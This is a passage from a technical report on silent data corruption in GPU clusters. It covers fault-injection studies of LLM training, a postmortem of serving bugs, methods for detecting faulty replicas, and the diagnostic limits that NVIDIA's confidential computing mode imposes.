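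Whether a machine made errors also depended on the size of the model. One machine made none with the default model but produced NaNs with a wider one. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't stop the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. Another machine computed correctly for a model with a width of 1,024 but failed at 2,048. A test that uses a much smaller model than the real one may therefore miss the fault.

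The follow-up also tested limits on the size of each gradient value. The strictest fixed limit prevented divergence but raised the loss on healthy hardware by 2.2 percent. A limit based on each weight's recent gradients raised it by only 0.6 percent and kept the worst faulty machine's result within 0.83 percent of the healthy one. Neither method prevented the NaNs.

### What simulated GPU defects look like

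Researchers can see what real faults do by studying faulty machines, but they can't choose where or when those faults occur. Fault injection lets them control both by deliberately changing numbers during training and observing the effect, although the results are only as realistic as the changes they make.

Gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues provide a standard for judging this. They ran 63 small test programs on a circuit model with only two of the GPU's processing units, fixing one wire at a time at 0 or 1. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption. About half of the wrong values were zeros, and most of the rest had several flipped bits.

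Single-bit flips never made up more than 40 percent of the corrupted values, compared with 72 to 98 percent in reports on CPUs. Flips occurred least often in the exponent. An experiment that flips one exponent bit at a time therefore tests an unusual and harmful kind of error.

The simulations leave out defects that only slow a signal. Tung and colleagues argue that such defects would produce similar patterns because their errors pass through the same circuits, but they did not test this. They also did not train a model.

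### LLM-PRISM on lasting faults

In *LLM-PRISM*, a team mostly from NVIDIA simulated faults in the H100's circuit design and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. The team then reproduced these patterns in real training on 16 H100s, with one GPU acting as the defective one. It completed 7,664 training runs with two small models of 124 million and 355 million weights.

Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of the runs finished with perplexity within 1 percent of a fault-free run's. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Faults in up to 1 percent of steps had no measurable effect on it, but faults in 5 percent or more caused damage.

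A few runs can end very badly even when the typical run is barely affected. With a fault at every step in the FP16 format, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but one run in 20 ended at 192 or higher.

The number format strongly affected how the smaller model failed:

| Format | Normal perplexity | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
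| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because the perplexity of its finished runs varied least. But FP8 also had the smallest share of runs that ended normally, which makes it the least resilient by that measure. An operator might still prefer it, since a crash is much easier to notice than a slightly worse model.

A model could be damaged even when its perplexity was normal. The team gave some of the larger models two language tests, and even those whose loss had recovered or never visibly changed scored lower than fault-free models.

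The paper assumes the rates at which a defect becomes active, and the overall share of normal runs depends on how many runs used each rate. It also gives more weight to single-bit flips, although Tung and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper, found that most corrupted values had several flipped bits. Each run had only one defect, and both models were tiny by current standards.

### TrainSDC on which errors persist

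A large jump in the loss may fade within a few steps, while a small change may last. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both the largest change in loss and the change that remained at the end. They used two models with about 130 million weights and, in 1 percent of training steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers.

The effect of an error depended on which part of attention it changed. For each token, attention calculates a query and a key, which determine how much the tokens draw on one another, and a value, which carries the information they pass on. Errors in values caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded, while errors in queries and keys caused small jumps but left the largest lasting changes. A monitor that detects sudden jumps would therefore tend to miss the errors with the largest lasting effects.

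In the backward pass, errors in nearly every part of the model did lasting harm. Gradients are usually small, with many zeros in their exponents, and changing one of those zeros to a 1 makes the gradient larger. For example, a BF16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536.

Xia and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and dividing them by the same number before the weight update. The example gradient becomes 2⁻⁵, with exponent bits 01111010. The same flip now divides it by 65,536, which usually does far less damage. The method doesn't protect the first exponent bit, which is still zero.

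The full system also computes queries and keys twice and monitors the size of other results. The team tested it on models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights and injected 813 faults over about 814 steps. Without protection, changing 100,000 numbers at a time made training diverge. With protection, the final loss was about 0.0006 above normal, and training took 1.7 to 6.8 percent longer.

The size monitor missed many small faults. In a separate test that changed ten numbers at a time, it detected 17 of 48 faults on one model and 7 of 48 on the other. But faults of that size left the final loss almost normal in the main test, so many of the errors that the monitor missed probably did little lasting harm to training.

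TrainSDC covers only brief faults that disappear when the software repeats a calculation. It would miss a lasting defect that produces the same wrong query twice. The random bit flips also lack the zeros and regular patterns that Tung and colleagues found.

### Repeating a suspicious step

Repeating a training step only when it looks wrong uses less compute. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao tested this defense at the Technical University of Berlin in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), using models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They flipped chosen bits in the matrix multiplication instructions of a single GPU.

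Only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss, and nearly all the damage came from the backward pass. Most training software limits this damage with gradient clipping. For example, if the total size of the gradient is 100 and the limit is 1, the software divides every gradient value by 100. But if one error makes the total infinite, clipping reduces every valid value to zero, and in a large job all the GPUs would lose that step's work.

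The team's detector monitors the size of the weight updates. If it changes suddenly, especially together with a jump in the gradients, the software repeats the step. The researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, each lasting one to five steps:

| Model | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
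| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The damaged models were about 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, so the roughly 100 faults set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps each. The detector slowed training by 1 percent or less.

This is close to a best case for repetition, because Altenbernd and colleagues switched the fault off during the repeated step, while on a real defective GPU the error could recur. They expect the repeated result to differ because the GPU will probably schedule the work differently. That is not certain, and relying on different scheduling conflicts with the fixed scheduling that Google and ByteDance use for their replays. The team also deliberately made the faults severe by choosing sensitive operations and exponent bits.

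### Whether training absorbs small errors

All the training studies found that many errors leave the loss almost unchanged. They disagree about how many errors a model can tolerate:

| Study | Little or no effect on the loss | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Errors at every step on one machine during pretraining | Spikes on three machines during fine-tuning |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Faults in up to 1% of steps | Faults in 5% of steps or more |
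| Xia and colleagues | Not established | Query and key errors in 0.1% of steps |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Faults in 0.1% of steps | Faults in 1% of steps, slightly; 10%, strongly |

The results disagree partly because the studies measure damage differently. *LLM-PRISM* ignores changes in perplexity below 1 percent, or about 0.01 in the loss. Xia and colleagues count a loss change of 0.0005 as lasting damage, so they can find harm where *LLM-PRISM* would report none. They also changed 100,000 numbers at once, far more than a small arithmetic defect might affect.

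The studies also differ on where errors matter. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, but *LLM-PRISM* found it among the most vulnerable parts. The two studies tested faults of different sizes and patterns, so both results could be right for the faults tested.

Known corruption rates in production are low by comparison. Google's replays during Gemini 2.5 training revealed corruption in about 0.015 percent of steps, although the replays may have missed some errors. Large jobs also dilute small errors. If one of 128 replicas has a gradient that is off by 5.1 percent, averaging reduces the error to about 0.04 percent of a typical gradient. Averaging does not protect against a NaN or an extremely large value.

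The Amazon fine-tuning results suggest that a model with a normal loss is usually as good as one trained without faults, but *LLM-PRISM* found lower test scores. An operator who discovers a defective GPU weeks late should compare the model's test scores with those of an earlier checkpoint before deciding whether to discard the work. This comparison can miss damage because both checkpoints might have scored higher without the fault. No study has yet measured the effect on a large model over a full training run.

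## Wrong outputs in serving fleets

A serving fleet runs many replicas of a finished model. Each replica is a group of GPUs that holds a copy of the weights and answers users' requests on its own. Unlike in training, a defective GPU in one replica can't corrupt the others, because replicas don't combine their results or change the weights. But this separation also makes the fault harder to notice.

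In training, every GPU's work affects a single loss curve, and a sudden jump can alert engineers. Serving has no such curve, because nobody knows the right answer to a user's request in advance. Answers also differ on healthy hardware, since the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A bad GPU affects only the requests sent to its replica. If one replica in 1,000 gets a tenth of its answers wrong, only 0.01 percent of the fleet's answers are wrong.

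Meta warns that a persistent fault can change both recommendations and the text that language models generate. Wrong results can also bypass privacy or integrity rules, such as when a model that screens posts approves one it should block. Anomaly detectors can catch large deviations, but engineers need resource-intensive measurements from each stage of the computation to trace small ones. According to Meta, this work can involve hundreds of engineers, and the cluster cannot be used until they find the faulty server.

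### How one error changes an answer

A language model answers in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache, and produces the first token. In decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, using the cache and the tokens so far. A wrong token therefore affects all later ones. According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), the result may be incoherent text, a drift in meaning or an abrupt failure.

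Many single errors have no effect on the answer. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the GPU instructions of six small models (124 million to 3.2 billion weights) running on an A100. Each model ran 4,000 times, with one to eight flips per run. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or any token differed from the fault-free answer.

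Overall, 21.7 percent of runs were abnormal with one flip and 85.6 percent with eight. If each flip independently had a 21.7 percent chance of causing trouble, eight flips would give almost the same figure:

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 85.9 percent

So most single errors leave a model's answer unchanged, but a GPU that makes several errors per answer could change most of its answers. The experiment is only a rough guide to real defects. It counts a harmless change of wording as corruption, and it spreads the flips over random instructions, while a defective GPU may fail repeatedly in one circuit. Tung and colleagues also found that single flips were a minority of the errors caused by simulated GPU defects.

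The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three open-weight models on 13 tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and coding. The models were most vulnerable during prefill and the calculation of the first token. The researchers therefore propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing. For a 500-token answer, this adds one step, or about 0.2 percent. But the repeat reuses the KV cache, so the comparison would miss an error that prefill had already stored there.

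These studies mainly simulate brief errors on healthy chips. *ReaLM* (2025) leaves out permanent faults on the grounds that they are relatively easy to detect. But at ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostics missed about 28 of 40 GPUs that had corrupted training.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

The most detailed public account of wrong outputs in a serving fleet is about software and configuration errors, not defective chips. In August and September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The case is still useful here because a defective GPU could look much the same from outside: some users get bad answers while others see nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs:

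| Bug | Start | What went wrong | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | September 4 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Misconfigured TPU servers occasionally produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai words in an English answer | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | A routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong results | September 4 |

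The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. The share was smaller on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

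About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, random routing would have given someone who sent 45 requests a 30 percent chance of this. But a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got many bad answers. A defective GPU would similarly give some users many bad answers in any fleet that keeps each conversation on one replica.

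The compiler bug arose from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculated the probability of each possible next token in the 16-bit BF16 format, but the TPU compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had used a workaround since December 2024. When engineers replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix, they exposed a second bug, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

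The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were active. ByteDance's defective GPUs also made fewer errors when engineers added heavy measurement, so this kind of inconsistency is not enough to tell whether hardware or software is at fault. A better test is to repeat the failing work on several machines of the same type. Under the same conditions, a compiler bug should appear on all of them, while an error from a defective chip should appear only on that chip.

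### Why diagnosis took more than a month

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and on September 4 fixed the routing logic, 30 days after the error began. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had by September 12 identified the causes of all the reported problems and taken measures against each.

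Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations missed the problem mainly because their results were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a bad server. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. The standard error of that score is about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to a bad server and every answer from it is wrong, the score falls by 0.64 points. The benchmark would need about 35,000 questions to make that drop three times the standard error. Many answers from a bad server would still be correct, so the real drop would be smaller and harder to detect.

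An evaluation that bypasses the production system can also miss a routing error. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers. It has also developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic does not estimate how long this delayed them. It plans to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It still asks users to report bad answers, since specific examples helped isolate the causes.

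### Known prompts with stored answers

An operator can test a replica by sending it a known prompt and comparing the answer with a stored one from a trusted machine, which doesn't require reading anyone's conversation. The operator should send some of these prompts directly to each replica, so that every GPU gets tested, and others through the normal routing system, which may itself be faulty.

The test uses little computing time. A ten-second prompt every ten minutes takes at most 1.7 percent of a replica's time, and less if the replica answers users' requests in the same batch. Engineers have to create new stored answers whenever a change to the model or software affects the output. Anthropic would need a separate set of answers for each type of hardware, because it serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

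This method works well for defects that affect many answers but poorly for rare ones. If a defect changes one answer in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At one test every ten minutes, that takes three weeks. A defect that depends on particular data may never appear on a small set of stored prompts, so it helps to use a large and varied set.

### Batch-invariant kernels

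The stored answer is useful only if a healthy replica reproduces it. The operator can remove random sampling by making the software always pick the most probable token, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiments, but the answer may still change with the number of other users.

The same prompt can produce different answers even when no hardware has failed. A server processes several requests together, and the batch size depends on traffic. Fast kernels often group their additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a prompt might produce the first when it runs alone and the second when it runs in a batch of 30. The rest of the answer can then be completely different.

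A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. If the software also removes the other sources of variation, healthy replicas of the same type should give identical bits for the same request, so even one differing bit is a reason to investigate.

A kernel that uses the same method for every batch size is slower, because it can't use the fastest method for each one. The slowdown is probably greatest for small batches, where splitting one request's additions differently would keep more of the GPU busy. It depends on the model, the hardware and the traffic, so operators have to measure it on their own systems. The slowdown from deterministic attention in training is a poor guide to the slowdown in serving, because it applies to the backward pass, which serving doesn't use. Anthropic also gave up some efficiency when it replaced its approximate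 method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, and it describes the loss as minor.

Without batch-invariant kernels, an operator can compare token probabilities and allow for small differences, as ByteDance's checksums do, but this may miss small errors. The operator can also run each test prompt alone, which keeps the batch size constant. But that test could miss a fault that, like Anthropic's compiler bug, appears only at other batch sizes.

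### Comparing replicas

Stored prompts cover only a tiny part of what users ask. To test real requests, an operator can rerun a sample of them on a second replica and compare the answers. If they differ, a third replica can show which of the first two is wrong, much as ByteDance's SDCHunter does in training. This also requires repeatable outputs, so every replica must make the same random choices.

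Repeating a 1 percent sample of requests adds about 1 percent to the fleet's computing. If a defective replica gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, this sample would catch an average of one error per 100,000 requests the replica handles. A busy replica might handle that many in a day or two. The user will usually have received the wrong answer by then, but the operator can remove the replica before it produces many more.

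Comparing replicas can miss a software bug they all share. It would also have missed the routing error at Anthropic if both copies of the request had gone to the wrong type of server. Stored answers from a version known to work are better for finding such errors.

Software can compare two answers and report only the replica's identity and the position of the first difference, so no engineer has to read the conversation. But engineers may need the original prompt to reproduce the fault, and they would then face the same privacy limits as those at Anthropic.

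Meta's divergence detection method does not need a second replica. It records the usual range of outputs for each neuron and looks for values outside that range. Because the overhead is high, Meta suggests applying it to a sample of requests. It would probably miss a wrong value that falls within the usual range.

### Health checks on serving hardware

Operators also test the GPUs themselves. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (October 2026) describes a platform that Netflix is building for training and inference. The platform combines layered health checks with automated repairs and uses fault-tolerant training to keep jobs running when hardware fails.

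*Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) describes such layers at Modal, a cloud company that rents more than 20,000 GPUs from several providers. Modal checks machines when they start, monitors them passively while they work, and runs active tests at least once a week. The active tests need the whole GPU, so it can't serve users while they run. CoreWeave's *Ask an Engineer* describes the same constraint at another cloud company, which runs its active checks on new and idle machines.

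A serving fleet can schedule these tests more easily than a large training job can, because it can drain one replica while the others continue. The best schedule depends on the type of service. Netflix answers recommendation and search requests in real time but processes speech recognition and translation in large batches, often on a schedule, according to QCon San Francisco's *Failing in Layers* (2026), the summary of a talk by two Netflix engineers. GPUs that process batches would be easier to test, because the operator could test them between batches. The operator could also recheck part of a batch before using the results.

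### No published rate for serving

No operator appears to have published how often silent data corruption occurs in a serving fleet. Meta describes the problem but gives no rate for inference. Its estimate of about one silent fault per thousand devices doesn't show how many answers were wrong. Anthropic's percentages don't provide the rate either, because they measure the effects of software and configuration errors.

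ByteDance's checks during training jobs found 0.37 defective GPUs per million GPU-hours. At that rate, the 918-GPU NVIDIA serving cluster described at the start would have had about one defective GPU in 18 weeks, compared with 5,762 restarts of its serving software. This is a rough guess, and the true number could be quite different because serving uses different kernels and number formats and loads the chips less steadily. To measure it, an operator would have to compare outputs across a large fleet for months and then confirm each suspect GPU with hardware tests.

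## What NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocks

Nearly all the diagnosis described so far depends on administrators who can log in to a server, read the driver's messages and start a test. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode takes much of that access away from them. NVIDIA introduced the mode in 2023 with the H100, and cloud companies such as Verda now rent out GPUs that run in it. A model's owner can use such a GPU without trusting the cloud company's staff with the weights.

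### A protected machine, encrypted transfers and signed proof

The model runs in a protected virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The operator can start and stop this machine but can't read its memory. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the virtual machine, and no other virtual machine can use its GPUs.

The CPU also prevents the GPU from reading the protected machine's memory directly, so data has to take a detour. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the route:

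1. The driver encrypts the data and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that both sides can reach.
2. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it in its own memory.
3. Results return by the same route in reverse.

Each message carries a tag calculated from its contents and a secret key. If the contents change in transit, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails with an error, so a faulty link is less likely to corrupt data silently. The mode doesn't detect arithmetic errors, because the GPU encrypts and tags whatever number its circuits produce.

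The GPU calculates with unencrypted numbers. Verma and Drean (2026) point out in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the mode adds almost no overhead once the data is on the GPU. A defective arithmetic circuit should therefore make the same kinds of errors with the mode on or off. The error rate may differ, because the mode changes the timing of the work. ByteDance's defective GPUs made fewer errors when heavy instrumentation changed the timing.

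The owner also needs proof, called attestation, that the GPU is genuine and that the protection is on. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU in the factory, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA's verification service compares the report with reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements". According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the evidence also covers the CPU's protection, and the check usually runs only once, at startup. If everything matches, the owner's key server can release the key that decrypts the model.

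### Why a GPU in the developer setting fails attestation

The operator chooses the setting with a privileged command on the host (the physical server) and then resets the GPU. The setting persists across reboots and power cycles.

| Setting | What it does | Can the GPU receive a protected model? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal operation | No |
| On | Full protection, with performance counters off | Yes |
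| Developer tools ("devtools") | Same workflow as "on", but profilers and performance counters work | No |
| Protected PCIe | Protection for eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine | Yes |

The last column assumes that the owner's key server insists on attestation.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the developer setting differ. In its 2023 announcement, NVIDIA says the security protections are disabled, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption stays on and only the counters become available. Either way, people can observe the GPU's work more closely than the owner agreed to. NVIDIA (2025) confirms in its August release notes that the signed report identifies a GPU in this setting and that attestation fails.

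The GPU still runs programs in the developer setting. With the mode fully on, the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" flag after attestation, but in the developer setting the flag is already set. An engineer can therefore profile a test model, but not one whose key depends on attestation, so the developer setting won't help diagnose a fault that appears only with the real weights.

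The "devtools" setting may not be available everywhere. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, written for Kubernetes clusters, lists only "on", "off" and "ppcie" as options for a server, although NVIDIA's description of the component that applies them includes "devtools".

### Tools that stop working

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists most of the blocked tools, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add the hardware debugging port and the limits on the management controller.

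| Tool | Normal use | With the mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Measuring how busy each part of the chip is | Off |
| Nsight profilers | Recording what a program does and when | Unavailable |
| CUDA event timing | Timing work on the GPU | "Inaccurate. Not recommended" |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Letting network cards read and write GPU memory directly | Unsupported |
| JTAG | Debugging the chip through a hardware port | Off |
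| Management controller | Reading temperatures, counters and inventory without the main operating system | Card health only |
| Multi-Process Service | Letting several programs share a GPU | Unsupported |

NVIDIA turns the counters off because they could reveal what a program is doing. Losing them probably doesn't make silent errors much harder to find, since the counters looked normal on the defective ByteDance GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined. It matters more for diagnosing slow GPUs, where engineers want to know which part of the chip is slowing the rest.

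Unreliable event timing also makes it much harder to find a GPU that is 2 percent slow, though an ordinary clock would still reveal one that takes many times as long as it should. Bad timing can affect results too. Unless operators have turned off automatic tuning, as they do for deterministic replay, two healthy machines might pick different kernels and round differently.

In 2026 NVIDIA reported a partial remedy, in which FlashInfer, a library of kernels for serving models, now uses the GPU's global timer instead of event timing when the mode is on. Other tools that depend on event timing would need similar changes.

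The lack of direct network access to GPU memory matters most for training jobs that span many servers. Gradients have to be encrypted between GPU and CPU and pass through the protected machine's own memory before they reach the network, which slows both training and replays on several servers. Engineers also can't test the direct path between a GPU and its network card while the mode is on. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a packaged version of the system that became generally available in 2026, don't announce support for this direct path.

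Some tests fail even on healthy hardware. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, a sample program that measures bandwidth and latency between GPUs will fail in Protected PCIe mode. A technician who doesn't know this could send a working server for repair.

Without the Multi-Process Service, short tests like those Meta runs with Ripple are also harder to run beside live work. A test would probably have to take turns with the model instead of running at the same time.

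### A restart wipes the GPU

When the driver starts, it sets up encryption keys with the GPU. If the driver exits, those keys are lost, and the GPU won't accept new ones until a reset has cleared its memory. In *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, Nertney (2026) tells administrators to prevent accidental key loss by turning on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. A crashed program can then restart without a GPU reset. Rebooting the protected machine, however, shuts it down completely, and the operator has to launch it again.

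Reloading the weights takes longer with confidential computing on, but not very long. Verma and Drean measured transfers to a B300 at 15 gigabytes per second with the mode on, using the faster of two methods, and at most 55.7 gigabytes per second with it off. At those rates, loading 200 gigabytes of weights would take about 13 seconds instead of four, if storage could keep up.

More seriously, a reset can hide the fault, as a reboot did for one GPU at ByteDance. A reset also completes any pending row remapping, so a later memory test checks the spare row instead of the one that failed. Only someone with access to the protected machine can save the error records and test the GPU before the driver exits.

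### What the operator sees from outside

With the mode on, the host has no NVIDIA driver to log Xid messages, and an administrator can't start DCGM there. Instead, a placeholder driver on the host holds the GPU and passes it to the protected machine. If an administrator installs the normal driver on the host and that driver takes control of the GPU, the protected machine can no longer use the GPU.

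NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, from June 2026, describes what an operator should be able to monitor when another company owns the model. Host readings include the GPU's health, mode and firmware state, and the state of the CPU, storage and network. Software inside the protected machine can report speed, delays, GPU utilization and application errors, but not prompts or answers. The model's owner decides which of these the software reports.

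The stated aim is "enough signal to debug availability", which is different from checking for correct answers. A GPU that silently returns wrong numbers could look normal in all of these readings. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers problems such as failed attestation, missing keys and a GPU in the wrong mode, but not wrong results.

The operator can't log in to investigate either. Under the appendix's acceptance tests, remote logins, debugging and memory dumps of the protected machine must fail unless they go through an emergency procedure that exposes no model data or keys. In an emergency, the operator may replace the protected machine to restore service. If the replacement changes any software that attestation covers, the key server withholds the production keys until someone reviews and registers the new version.

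### What still works

NVIDIA's late 2025 guide doesn't list ECC counts, Xid messages or DCGM among the unsupported features, but doesn't confirm that they work. The table separates what NVIDIA documents from what is likely given how the system works.

| Reading or test | From the host | Inside the protected machine |
|---|---|---|
| General GPU health, mode and firmware state | Yes | Mode: yes, with the `nvidia-smi` command |
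| Xid messages | Not from a host driver, since there is none | Very likely, because the driver runs there |
| ECC error counts | NVIDIA's guides don't specify | Likely, through the driver |
| Temperature | NVIDIA's guides don't specify | Likely, through the driver |
| DCGM tests | No, while the protected machine has the GPU | Likely for most tests |
| Checksums and deterministic replay | No | Likely, because they are ordinary GPU programs |

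The management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, can still detect a card that has clearly failed. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it can read only anonymous information about the card's health. They don't specify whether this includes temperatures or memory errors, which operators need for earlier warnings.

DCGM needs the most preparation. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access* documentation for confidential containers, NVIDIA's management software installs DCGM on ordinary servers but not on confidential ones. NVIDIA's list for the current version also omits DCGM, so someone has to add it to the protected machine's software. Because attestation checks that software, the owner would have to approve the addition before the key server released the model.

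Some DCGM results may also be misleading. Verma and Drean found that transfers from "pinned" memory, normally the fastest kind, fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 in this mode, so a PCI Express test with a minimum speed chosen for normal operation could fail a healthy GPU. DCGM readings from performance counters will presumably be missing. NVIDIA's late 2025 guide doesn't address whether the EUD tests run in this mode.

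Operators can also shut down the protected machine and test the GPU without it. During the shutdown, the GPU resets and its firmware clears its memory, so no weights remain. The operator can then turn the mode off and run the usual diagnostics. This suits tests like Meta's Fleetscanner, which run on drained servers anyway, but it doesn't help with a fault that appears only during the owner's workload.

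Turning off confidential computing mode for one suspect GPU may affect the whole server. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, every GPU on a confidential container host must be in this mode and belong to the same protected machine. An operator would therefore have to drain all eight GPUs in the server to test one with the mode off.

### Differences between Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

At first, each protected machine could have only one GPU, which ruled out the largest models. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still list that limit for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. By 2026, NVIDIA's release notes for confidential containers and Nertney's deployment guide both included multi-GPU support for the B200. NVIDIA reports support for up to eight GPUs on its B300 systems.

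| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected machine | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | One, or up to eight |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Fabric Manager, which controls the NVLink switches | Inside the protected machine | On the host, or in a separate maintenance machine |

Where Fabric Manager runs could affect diagnosis. On Blackwell, the operator keeps control of the switches and may be able to investigate a bad NVLink connection from that side, while on Hopper the operator needs help from someone inside the protected machine.

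In Nertney's sample output for Hopper's multi-GPU mode, the status command reports the confidential computing state as "OFF" while Protected PCIe is active, because the two are separate settings. A monitoring script that reads only that line would raise a false alarm. The encryption counter can also run out, which makes transfers fail and crashes the application, according to the August 2025 notes. That could look like a hardware fault, but the remedy is to restart the protected machine.

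The late 2025 list of blocked functions covers single GPUs and Hopper's Protected PCIe mode but has no separate entries for several Blackwell GPUs in one protected machine. For example, programs can share GPU memory with one another in single-GPU mode but not in Protected PCIe mode, and the list doesn't show which rule applies to the multi-GPU Blackwell setup.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, also supports confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. VentureBeat reports that the rack-scale Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a list of tool limits specific to Rubin, and the 2026 release notes for confidential containers include only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

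### How much the mode slows the work

In NVIDIA's own table, confidential computing mode reduces serving throughput by an average of 3.9 percent, slightly more than the 2 percent loss implied by its advertised 98 percent of normal performance. The table compares a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on B300 GPUs with the mode on and off, in 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 percent, and only two of the 14 tests showed a loss of 2 percent or less.

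Verma and Drean measured much larger performance losses with software not adapted to the mode. Their company sells confidential inference, so it has an interest in the mode's success, but the slowdown also raises its costs. They ran most of the serving tests only once, and they turned on the CPU's memory encryption along with the GPU's protection.

| Work | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
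| Serving Qwen 3.5, adapted software (NVIDIA's test) | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Serving Gemma 4, standard vLLM software, 8 requests at once | One B300 | 11–22% |
| Serving Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Eight B300s | 30–48% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights of Gemma 4 | Eight H200s | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.3 | Eight B300s | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights for Gemma 4 | Eight H200s | 32.3% |
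| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights for Llama 3.3 | Eight B300s | 29.7% |

A 21 percent loss of throughput makes a job take about 27 percent longer. These are fine-tuning runs on single servers, so they don't show how much the mode would slow training a large model across thousands of GPUs. The slowdown there could well be greater without direct network access to GPU memory.

Most of the slowdown comes from communication. The CPU sends the GPU a command to start each kernel. On a B300, each command took 26 microseconds with the mode on and 7.4 with it off, so starting 1,000 kernels one by one would take about 19 milliseconds longer. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of kernels as a CUDA graph and starting the whole sequence with one command. When Verma and Drean turned CUDA graphs off in vLLM, the slowdown in generating tokens grew by 25 to 35 percentage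 points.

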